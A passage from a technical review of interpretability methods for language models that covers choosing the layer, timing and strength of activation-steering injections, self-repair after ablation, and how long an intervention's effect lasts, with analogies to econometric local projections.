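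Both measures depend on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett gave five models facts about which points in a small graph are connected, and asked about either a direct connection or a path through a third point. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the question raised one head's influence on a later head from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and reduced its influence on a later residual-stream site. A layer or head chosen on one task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

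They also report that the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance in all four models where they compared the two. But a single residual-stream site made up at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance pattern, so that pattern had little room to change. Among the three attention heads alone, importance changed more than influence in two of the four models.

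Narrowing to one component can also fail because the effect has spread across several components. An early injection switched Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B from reading one fact to reading another on all 512 prompts where the two facts gave different answers, but restoring either of two later heads to its original output undid less than 2% of the shift.

### Three factors behind an injection's effect

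Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same vector can work at one site and fail at another. They mark each token that expresses the concept with a 1 and every other token with a 0. If $r$ is this list of marks and $p$ the next-token probabilities, the concept's total probability is $r^\top p$. For a small injection $v$, it changes by approximately

$$\Delta (r^\top p) \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

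The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are both weighted by token probability.

- Capacity is how strongly the injection changes the logits relative to one another, whichever tokens benefit.
- Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can move. If the concept's tokens have total probability $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 and about 0.1 when $q$ is 0.01.
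- Alignment is whether the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens. If it is negative, the injection suppresses the concept.

Responsiveness depends only on the model's original prediction, so it is the same at every layer for a given outcome. Differences between layers must come from capacity and alignment, at least for injections small enough for the formula to hold.

Across 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity alone reduced an injection's effect by 84% and low responsiveness alone by 95%, while low alignment alone could reverse it. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token had the highest capacity for a "green" injection, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. The predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the last token.

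The main problem with intervening in early layers is that the best direction for a concept changes from text to text. Shafran and Geva computed this direction for the same concept in different texts and found that the directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers. A direction borrowed from another text had less than a tenth of the alignment of the local one in early layers, and up to 40% in later layers. A fixed concept vector injected early can therefore have a strong effect in one text and almost none in another.

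The formula also helps build better vectors. When Shafran and Geva restricted a classifier's vector to high-capacity directions, its median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while its accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the ordinary classifier had learned was apparently useful for detecting the concept but not for changing the output.

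### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can have a small effect even if the model normally relies on it. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared an attention layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the predicted token's score, with the total effect of replacing its output with the output from another prompt. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because later layers also lose information they may need.

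A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally suppress the most likely token suppressed it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same pattern for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so this step scales up what remains.

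Ablation can understate a component's effect when other components compensate for its removal. In GPT-2 Small's name task, three attention heads copy the right name to the output, yet removing all three lowers that name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) find such backups by removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

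The word "backup" suggests that a component switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied those neurons along a scale $\lambda$, from 1 (the normal value) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement), and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of 81 directions, the contribution depended on $\lambda$ roughly as a straight line:

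$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In 52 cases $\gamma$ was negative, so the component always counteracts the main neurons, and deleting their signal only removes what it was counteracting. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two other values with a median error of 9% of the component's range.

This account is compatible with what Gong and colleagues found. A component with own = 1 and $\gamma = -1$ contributes nothing when $\lambda$ is 1, so it looks idle in the intact model, but it contributes 1 when the signal is gone ($\lambda = 0$). A switch could give the same two values, and only measurements at intermediate signal strengths can distinguish it from a linear response. Ahmad and colleagues tested a single kind of question at one token, so the linear relationship may not hold for longer text.

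A researcher should therefore vary a component's activation in steps within its natural range instead of only deleting it, and report both the direct and total effects. But if the aim is to find out how a concept affects the text, compensation by later layers is part of that effect and not an error to remove.

Injections can fade in the same way. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a vector injected at a single layer disappeared within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour, while injecting over a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. But a wider range is not always better. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), injecting at layers 18 to 20 of a 36-layer model matched the target author's style 36% of the time, compared with 2.5% for injecting at all 36 layers. Injecting at several layers also combines different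 shocks, which makes the response harder to interpret.

### The best site to patch and the best site to edit

The layer where patching locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared localization with editing success on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much restoring each layer helped recover the correct answer. They then edited the feed-forward weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

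Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor results, because edits at every other layer tested succeeded more than 96% of the time on average. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, measures and models. Tracing did predict success when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

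A successful edit is also weak evidence that the model stores the concept at that site. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Heads chosen by linear classifiers worked much better than random heads when the edits used simple concept vectors, but random heads often did just as well when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set. They then trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five stood out in the classifier tests.

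*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* found that at least one of its methods for selecting sites beat classifiers or random choice in 94% of comparisons with simple difference-of-means vectors, but in 44% with trained interventions. A trained intervention can control the output from many sites, so careful selection matters most for simple vectors.

How closely the sites found by tracing match the sites where editing works also depends on the model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tracing results and editing success were strongly correlated across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33). These models don't generate text from left to right, so the figures may not apply to autoregressive models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localized editing with ordinary fine-tuning for correcting AI agents in five model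 families, and found no general rule for when localized editing works better.

A researcher who wants to control the generated text should therefore test the intervention at different sites and choose the one where it works best. To claim that the model normally uses the concept at that site, they also need patching or graded ablation on ordinary text.

### Early, middle or late

The horizon and the outcome suggest where to begin the sweep:

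| Effect to measure | Where to begin | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The next token only | Upper layers, at the last position | The injection merely promotes particular words |
| Later tokens of a fixed text | Below the layer where patching that position stops working | Later layers cancel part of the effect |
| The content or style of a long answer | Middle layers, from about 35% to 70% of the way up | The best layer changes with the model and the behaviour |
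| What the model infers from the concept | The first layers where changing the concept has an effect | A fixed vector works in some texts but not others |

Late layers may also need stronger injections. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried to steer individual features in Gemma-2-2B and found that its range of strengths no longer worked at layer 24, 92% of the way through the model. The study attributes this to the much larger activation norms there, which make an injection of fixed size relatively weaker. Scaling the injection to each layer's activation norm avoids this part of the problem.

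If several layers work about equally well, the lowest suits a study of how the concept spreads, because more of the model's processing comes after the injection. The highest suits a study of the concept's immediate effect on word choice, because fewer layers remain to alter it. The prompts used to choose the layer should differ from those used for the final measurement. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) chose the layer in one model because it produced the most of the behaviour under study, and acknowledges that choosing layers by favourable results could bias its findings.

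## Choosing the moment, duration and strength during generation

To intervene while the model is generating text, the researcher needs a rule for when to inject, such as "at the last token of the prompt" or "just before the next verb", and must decide how many tokens to inject at and how strongly. These choices depend on one another, because a strength that is harmless at one token can turn the text into nonsense when applied at every token.

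### Just before the model picks the word

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* tried several moments on the same sentence. Llama-3.1-8B read two sentences, each written twice, followed by "It is snowing." written once. Without an injection, it copied the last sentence. The experimenters then added a past-tense direction at different tokens:

| Where they added the direction | What the model wrote |
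|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The generated token just before the verb ("It") | It was snowing. |
| The first generated verb token ("is") | It is snowing. |
| The newest token at every step | It was a day… |

The activation at each token determines the next token. An injection at "It" can change the verb because the model is about to choose between "is" and "was", but by "is" the model has already chosen. Injecting at the final prompt token, where the model chooses "It", was one token too early, and the effect didn't last long enough to change the verb. Changing only the last token of the verb in the prompt also failed, probably because the model could still copy "is" from the start of the verb.

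Injecting at every step gave the right tense, but the output no longer mentioned snow. The study concludes that late or extended injection can change the topic or make the text degenerate. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers two tenses with three examples per task and uses greedy decoding, which can hide small effects. But a larger test in the same study also supports the conclusion that the topic can change. When the experimenters asked for a random sentence and injected at every step, up to 94% of Llama's sentences and 96% of Qwen's took the target tense without degenerating, but the content often changed. A prompt that had produced a sentence about sunshine gave "I'm going to the store to buy some milk" under a future-tense injection.

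To inject just before a verb, the researcher can let the model write undisturbed, find the verb, go back to the token before it, and continue from there with and without the injection.

### Letting the text so far decide

A rule can also respond to what the model has written. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, allow an injection at only a fixed fraction of the generated tokens and ask which tokens to choose. The simpler of their two rules injects wherever the activation's coordinate along the concept direction falls below a threshold. The other, called CLABS, also keeps track of recent progress. It measures the shortfall $e_t$ from a target level, keeps a running average $\bar e_t$ of roughly the last five shortfalls, and injects with probability

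$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar e_t$$

limited to between 0 and 1. The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ set how strongly the rule reacts to the current shortfall and to the average. A long drift away from the concept therefore raises the probability more than a brief dip does.

Eshraghi and colleagues used these rules to make Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B write more fearfully, more sadly or less toxically. With the smallest budgets, both rules changed the behaviour two to three times as much as injecting at random tokens, a method from the group's earlier *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026). For fear and sadness, CLABS injected at about half of the tokens and achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of injecting at every token. The text also stayed more fluent. In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity (lower means more predictable text) was 23.0 without injections and 41.2 with an injection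 at every token. With injections at half of the tokens, it was 23.9 for CLABS and 30.2 for random timing.

Part of this advantage may come from the size of the pushes rather than their timing. After each injection, the software limits the coordinate along the concept direction to between 0 and 40. For fear in Gemma, the strength was 30, so ignoring a separate rescaling step, a token at 0 moves by the full 30, but a token at 25 moves by only 15. A rule that picks tokens with low coordinates therefore delivers larger pushes at the same nominal strength.

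Such rules also make the effect harder to measure. They inject where the text is furthest from the concept, so comparing injected tokens with other tokens in the same text can make the injection look useless or harmful, just as comparing hospital patients with other people can make hospitals look harmful. Random timing avoids this because it doesn't depend on the model's state. CLABS also makes a random draw at each token, so a researcher could compare tokens that had the same $p_t$ but different draws. A simpler method is to stop at the chosen token and continue the text with and without the injection.

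### Why the state must come from before the injection

Economists have a similar problem when they ask whether government spending has a larger effect in a recession. A common method is a local projection that depends on the state of the economy:

$$Y_{t+h} = \beta_0\, X_t + \beta_1\, S_{t-1} X_t + \text{error}$$

Here $X_t$ is the shock and $S_{t-1}$ is the state one period earlier, for example 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. *State-Dependent Local Projections and Vector Autoregressions* (Winkler, 2026) extends Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's result to this regression, which gives a weighted average of causal effects for each of the two states. For this to hold, the shock must be independent of the earlier state and of everything else that affects the outcome. Winkler leaves aside states that the shock changes in the same period, because the effect "in a given state" is then hard to define.

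Grouping runs by a token generated after the injection can hide the pulse's effect, as the toy model from earlier illustrates. After an off-topic token, a pulse raises the chance that the next token is on-topic from 0.1 to 0.4, an effect of 0.3. One token later, the effect is 0.24. Suppose a researcher groups the runs by the token generated just after the injection, to test whether this later effect is larger when the text is on-topic. With or without the pulse, the following token is on-topic with probability 0.9 if the grouping token is on-topic and 0.1 if it is off-topic. The estimated effect is therefore zero in both groups, because the pulse affects the later token only through the token used for grouping.

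Choosing the moment by looking at the outcome causes a different error. Suppose the researcher samples one undisturbed continuation, keeps only the moments where its next token was off-topic, and injects there. This selection makes the undisturbed on-topic rate zero, so the pulse seems to raise it by 0.4 instead of 0.3. The same error can occur when the researcher uses an undisturbed run to find the right moment, as with the verb. Sampling a fresh undisturbed continuation from the same token for the comparison avoids it.

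David, Giacomini and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal State-Dependent Local Projections* that any state fixed before the shock defines a group with its own causal response, even if the state isn't the real reason that effects differ. A researcher could group moments by the last token written, or by the coordinate along the concept direction just before the injection.

But fitting a straight line across the groups can miss a response that peaks in the middle. David and colleagues found that firms' investment responded most to monetary policy when the firms were near the average distance from default, and less on either side. The usual linear model missed this peak. A concept injection should often produce a similar one, since a probability has little room to move when it is already close to 0 or 1. Averaging the response separately for low, middle and high values of the state would show it.

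The text can also leave its initial state after the injection. In Winkler's example, the economy stays in its current state with probability 0.8. In state 0, a shock raises the outcome by 0.5, and 85% of that carries over to the next period. In state 1, the shock raises the outcome by 1.5, but only 20% carries over. For an economy that was in state 0 just before the shock, the average response one period later is

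$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

A conventional state-dependent VAR multiplies the average immediate effect, 0.7, by the persistence of state 0 and gets 0.595, which is more than the response on either possible path (0.425 or 0.30). For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't estimate the response at long horizons by multiplying one-token effects. It is safer to group the runs by their state before the injection and measure the response at each horizon directly.

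### One pulse or many

A pulse is easier to interpret than a sustained intervention because every later change goes back to one moment. With an injection at every token, the response at any point mixes the fresh effect of the latest injection with what remains of the earlier ones. If a pulse has an effect of 1 that shrinks to 0.8 of its size with each token, the total effect at the fifth of five equal injections is

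$$1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 = 3.36$$

With an endless series of pulses, the accumulated effect approaches $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ times the initial effect of a single pulse. The measured effects in two experiments at the same strength can therefore differ fivefold because one intervened once and the other at every step.

The sum assumes that the effects are additive, which a researcher can test. Inject at each of the five tokens in separate runs, add up the five responses at the last token, and compare the total with a run that contains all five injections. In the toy model, where each injection multiplies the odds of an on-topic token by 6, the results for a text that starts off-topic are:

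| Method | Extra chance that the fifth token is on-topic |
|---|---|
| First pulse (0.3) times 3.36 | 1.01 |
| Sum of five separately measured pulses | 0.87 |
| All five injections in one run | 0.56 |

Without any injection, the fifth token already has a 0.34 chance of being on-topic, so both predictions imply a probability above 1. Each injection makes the text more on-topic, so the next one can add less.

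Real models seem to behave similarly. CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect by injecting at half of the tokens, but it would have achieved only 50% if every injection added the same amount. Eshraghi and colleagues also point out that the choice of tokens wouldn't matter if all injections had equal effects.

The effect of a pulse may not shrink steadily either. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, gave three models a repeated list of 64 random tokens and slightly shrank the input vector of one token. The effect on later activations faded at first, then peaked again 63 tokens after the altered token, one position before that token reappeared. Summing the effect over only the first five horizons would miss the second peak.

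A short intervention can still control a whole answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, injected only at the final prompt token, or at that token and the next four, in four models on five tasks. This often kept much of the effect of injecting throughout and did less damage to general ability. In one example, a single injection made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse a dangerous request without further injections. Injecting at the final prompt token failed in the tense example but works here because the first word of the answer usually determines whether the model refuses.

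The effect can also appear much later. In two of the tasks, the models first reasoned through a maths problem, and the early injection still influenced how they formatted the final answer. Zhu and Zhu do not establish whether the words already written or some lasting change in the activations carries the effect. They compared strengths in tenfold steps, such as 0.1, 1 and 10. The best strength for injecting throughout may lie between two of these steps, which would make short injections look better by comparison.

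Greater strength can partly replace a longer duration. Suppose a later token pays attention $a_i$ to each position $i$, and the experimenter injects with strength $\lambda$ at a set $S$ of positions. Zhu and Zhu show that a single injection at position $j$ has approximately the same effect on an attention head's output if its strength is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If the steered positions together receive 20% of a head's attention at a later token and position $j$ receives 5%, a single injection at $j$ has to be four times as strong as the steering at each position to have the same effect on that head's output. The match is exact only if the injection leaves the attention weights unchanged, and matching one head at one token doesn't guarantee the same text.

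Long interventions can also degrade conversations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models toward honesty or compassion over several turns. Adding the same vector at every token made the models repeat themselves, both within an answer and from one turn to the next. The models repeated themselves substantially less when the intervention changed only tokens that a classifier placed on the wrong side of its boundary. But the size of this intervention varies with the text, so the result doesn't show how the models respond to an intervention of fixed size.

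### When a lasting policy differs from a series of surprises

Economists have another reason to distinguish a brief shock from a lasting policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when they expect a policy to last. A household may save most of an unexpected one-off tax cut but spend a permanent one. Predictions about a new policy rule can therefore be wrong if they are based on how people responded to past surprises, a problem known as the Lucas critique.

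To estimate a policy's effects, McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, combine shocks that all arrive today but concern policy at different future dates, so that people expect the whole policy from the start. Suppose shock A raises the interest rate by 1 point now and 0.5 points next quarter, while shock B is news that the rate will rise by 1 point next quarter. A plus half of B gives a rise of 1 point in both quarters. If A lowers output today by 0.4% and B lowers it by 0.2%, the two-quarter policy lowers it by 0.5%. The method requires a linear economy in which people care about the expected path of policy, but not about why policy follows that path.

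A language model with fixed weights avoids most of this problem. It doesn't relearn its behaviour during the experiment, and nothing at an earlier token reveals that the experimenter will inject again later. Each injection in a sustained intervention is therefore unanticipated, so the experimenter can run the intervention directly instead of predicting its effects from shorter ones. The closest equivalent to news about the future is an injection into a plan, such as activating "green" at a line break to change a rhyme several words later.

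A model's response to an injection can change during the intervention, because later tokens depend on the altered activations and the text they produced. Some models correct themselves partway through an answer while the injection continues. The Lucas critique would apply much more directly to a model trained with the injection on, because its weights would adapt to the injection.

The idea of building a chosen path from several shocks carries over as long as the effects are roughly additive. Suppose the researcher wants to raise a concept by 1 and keep it there for five tokens. If 0.8 of the effect survives each step, the first injection should have size 1 and the other four size 0.2, because $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$. Five injections of size 1 would total 5 instead of 1.8 and raise the concept to 3.36 by the fifth token. Injecting at constant strength therefore makes the concept build up, which may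 be one reason injecting at every token does so much damage.

### Finding the range where the response is proportional

To find a suitable strength, a researcher can start with a wide range of sizes, from barely measurable to clearly excessive, and test each in both directions. If the response is proportional, dividing it by the strength gives the same number every time. In the toy model, with strength measured as the change in the log-odds of an on-topic token, the results after an off-topic token are:

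| Strength | Rise per unit, positive injection | Fall per unit, negative injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.074 |
| 1.8 (odds multiplied by 6) | 0.167 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.146 | 0.017 |

At a strength of 0.1, the response per unit of strength is close to the limiting value of 0.09 in both directions. At 1.8, the positive response per unit is more than three times the negative one, so the researcher can't rescale a response measured there to describe injections at other strengths or in the opposite direction.

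Luick found such a proportional range in real models. For reductions of up to about 10% in the vector at one token, doubling the reduction doubled the change in later activations. The shape of the response over later tokens stayed the same for reductions from 0.5% to 30%. However, the experiment used fixed text made of random tokens, and it shrank vectors rather than adding concepts to them. The result makes a proportional range plausible for concept injections, but each new direction needs its own test.

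Testing both positive and negative strengths also helps separate the concept's effect from general disruption. Half the difference between the two results gives the effect that reverses with the sign, and the average of the two changes gives the effect common to both signs. In Raj's open-ended tests, the reversing effect was 0.71 points for sycophancy and zero for hallucination.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used a simplified model of next-token prediction to predict the effects of a wider range of strengths, then tested the predictions on eleven language models. As the strength rises, the concept's overall presence in the text should follow an S-shaped curve. Most individual words should become more likely up to a point, then less likely as a few words come to dominate. A researcher who tracks only one word could therefore see the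 effect shrink while the concept is still becoming stronger. The experiments mostly matched these predictions, though at some strengths punctuation dominated and disrupted the S-shaped curve.

The same analysis gives a reason to prefer weak injections. When the strength is close to zero, the increase in the model's loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, while the intended effect usually grows in proportion to it. Halving a weak injection therefore usually halves the effect but cuts the added loss to a quarter.

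Weak injections are harder to measure in sampled text. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 takes about 15,000 samples per condition, while detecting a rise to 0.40 takes about 30. Reading the next token's probability directly removes the need for sampling at horizon 0, and using the same random numbers in both runs can reduce the number of samples needed at later horizons.

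### How strong is too strong

The largest usable strength depends heavily on where the experimenter injects. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, raised the strength until most outputs began to break down:

| Tokens injected | Limit for Gemma-2B | Limit for Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |
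| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

The limits differ by a factor of 17 in Gemma and 27 in Llama. The prompt tokens seem to be the sensitive ones, perhaps because altering all of them makes the question hard for the model to read. The total amount injected doesn't explain the difference. Answers could be up to 32 tokens long, so injecting at all generated tokens could add 32 times as much as injecting at the last prompt token, yet these two options had the same limits. Because the limits differ across positions, comparing positions at one shared strength would favor some over others.

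Limits also vary between models, but much of the variation comes from measuring strength in absolute units. In the tense study, effective strengths were 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen, whose activations are generally larger. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that the ends of the usable range differed between models by a factor of about 50 in absolute terms but less than two in relative terms. The relative limits ran from −1.40 to −2.79 on the negative side and from 2.11 to 4.11 on the positive side. The positive limits tended to be larger, which is another reason to test each sign separately.

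Rescaling doesn't remove all of the variation. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) steered two models toward particular programming languages and called a strength safe if it affected every target prompt and no control prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest safe strength was 8 for Rust, 4 for PHP and 0 for C#. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 0 for Rust and 2 for PHP and C#.

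The economists Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, call a policy intervention modest if it is small enough, compared with the usual policy surprises, that people wouldn't suspect a change of regime. The natural equivalent for a language model is to judge the size of an injection against how much ordinary activations vary along the same direction. If their standard deviation is 2, an injection of 3 is within the usual range and an injection of 20 is far outside it.

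The standard has to apply to the whole series of injections. Suppose each of five injections equals one standard deviation of the usual token-to-token surprises, and 0.8 of each effect survives every step. Five ordinary surprises partly cancel out, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^4 + 0.8^6 + 0.8^8} = 1.57$$

Five injections in the same direction add up to 3.36, or 2.1 standard deviations, which exceeds the common cut-off of two even though each injection is modest.

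Measuring strength relative to the activation's length can hide how extreme an injection is. In 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector typically has a component along any given direction that is 1/64 of its length, so an injection as long as the activation would be 64 times the usual variation. Ordinary text probably varies more than this along a real concept direction, but the researcher has to measure how much more.

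At very high strengths, the injected vector dominates the model's internal state. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the next-token probabilities then stop depending on the prompt, because the final normalization step removes the vector's size and leaves only its direction. A researcher can check for this by applying the same injection to two unrelated prompts and seeing whether the predictions become the same. The paper recommends first ruling out such strengths, then picking the one that makes the concept most visible without exceeding a set loss of quality. That method suits controlling the text, but the proportional range is a better choice for tracing a concept's normal effects.

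An intervention can produce an unnatural activation even when every coordinate stays within its usual range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike the model's natural ones, and illustrates this with a patch that takes one coordinate from a real activation. The coordinate is normal, but its combination with the others may never occur in practice, as when an otherwise English activation gets a strongly French value. The patch can be harmless if later layers treat the new activation like a natural one, or misleading if it triggers a different computation. A researcher can check for the misleading case by reducing the strength in steps. If the response per unit of strength changes sharply as the activation returns to its normal range, the stronger injection probably measured something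 other than the concept's ordinary effect.

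## Measuring the effect along a fixed text

When both runs continue with the same words, any difference at the later tokens must have travelled through the activations. Xiang's *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* gives the most detailed measurements of how such a difference fades, but it changed the prompt instead of injecting a vector. Its method works just as well for an injection, though its numbers only partly apply.

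### From two runs to a curve

Suppose the researcher injects a vector at position $t$ and layer $\ell$. The measurement then takes five steps:

1. Collect several continuations whose wording doesn't depend on the injection. Xiang used eight passages from Wikipedia for each pair of prompts.
2. Run each continuation with and without the injection.
3. At every later position, and at every layer above $\ell$, subtract the activation without the injection from the activation with it.
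4. Average the differences over short windows of tokens and over the continuations.
5. Plot the size of the average difference against the distance $k$, with both axes logarithmic.

Noise inflates the measured size of the average effect, because measuring a vector's size means squaring its coordinates, and squared noise doesn't average to zero. Suppose the injection shifts one coordinate by 0.1 on average, but the shift varies between continuations with a standard deviation of 0.4. With eight continuations, the expected square of the average shift is $0.1^2 + 0.4^2/8 = 0.03$, three times the true value of 0.01. If the noise still adds 0.02 as the effect shrinks, the curve flattens and the effect seems to last longer than it does.

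Multiplying the shifts from two different continuations avoids the error, because their random parts are unrelated and average out. The unbiased estimate uses every such pair among $n$ continuations:

$$\hat S(k) = \frac{1}{d\,n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\Delta_{a,j}(k)\,\Delta_{b,j}(k)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\Delta_{a,j}(k)$ is the shift in coordinate $j$ on continuation $a$, $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $\sigma_j$ is how much coordinate $j$ ordinarily varies between continuations. The plot shows the square root of $\hat S$. When the effect is close to zero, $\hat S$ can be negative, which a logarithmic axis can't show. Xiang declined to interpret two layers of one model because their signal never rose above three times the sampling noise.

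This estimate averages the shifts across texts, so it keeps only the part that points in the same direction whatever the text. An injection might push the activations in a direction that depends on the words that follow, and averaging would then cancel much of the effect. Researchers should therefore also plot the average squared length of the individual shifts. Xiang found that this second curve falls more slowly in the deeper layers of a trained model, so part of the apparent fading there is a change of direction.

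On logarithmic axes, a power law, $k^{-\alpha}$, is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, while geometric decay bends downward more and more steeply. The distance can double from one measurement to the next, as long as each window is labelled by its midpoint. Labelling 16-token windows by their last token raised the exponents in Xiang's data by 0.05 to 0.10.

### How fast a changed prompt fades

Xiang compared pairs of prompts that differed in one word, in phrasing, in language or completely, using 100 pairs of each kind. In every model, the difference fell roughly as a power of the distance from the end of the prompt. An exponent of 0.6 means that 66% of the difference remains when the distance doubles, and 25% when the distance grows tenfold. The table gives the exponents, averaged over the four kinds of pair.

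| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer measured | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Beyond the first layers, the exponents were about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in most layers of untrained ones. Training therefore makes the prompt's influence fade faster, though one might expect the opposite.

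How much the prompts differ hardly affects how fast the difference they produce fades. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a change of one word. The unrelated sentences produce a larger difference, but it shrinks in the same proportion. The difference between paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

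The choice of fixed text matters more. When the continuation consisted of Wikipedia sentences in random order, the exponent for a one-word change in the last layer of trained Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests, without having tested it, that coherent text gives the model relevant recent words to attend to instead of the prompt. Measuring an injection on disconnected sentences could therefore overestimate how long its effect lasts in normal writing.

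A single exponent can also hide bumps that a plot of the whole curve would show. In the first layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the difference fell very steeply between 512 and 1,024 tokens and then much more slowly, with an exponent of 0.24 over the last doubling. At these distances, the model's attention to the prompt varied by about 30% around its long-run trend. The second peak that Luick found with a repeated list of tokens is a more extreme case.

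### Dilution and relay

The prompt's effect shrinks even though the prompt stays in the context. Xiang attributes this to dilution, since the prompt occupies a fixed number of positions and these make up a smaller share of what each new token can attend to as the text grows. If attention is uniform, a 20-token prompt gets half of it at distance 20, a tenth at distance 180 and a hundredth at distance 1,980.

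Relay slows this decline. It is influence that reaches a late position through intermediate tokens that have already absorbed it. The number of these tokens grows with the text, which partly offsets the prompt's shrinking share.

A simple model with uniform attention shows both processes. Let $\delta_m(k)$ be the size of the difference at distance $k$ after $m$ layers, $P$ the length of the prompt, and $g$ the gain, which is how strongly each layer writes what it reads. Then

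$$\delta_m(k) = \delta_{m-1}(k) + \frac{g}{P+k}\Big(P + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_{m-1}(j)\Big), \qquad \delta_0(k) = 0$$

Inside the brackets, $P$ is what the layer reads directly from the prompt, and the sum is what it reads from the later tokens.

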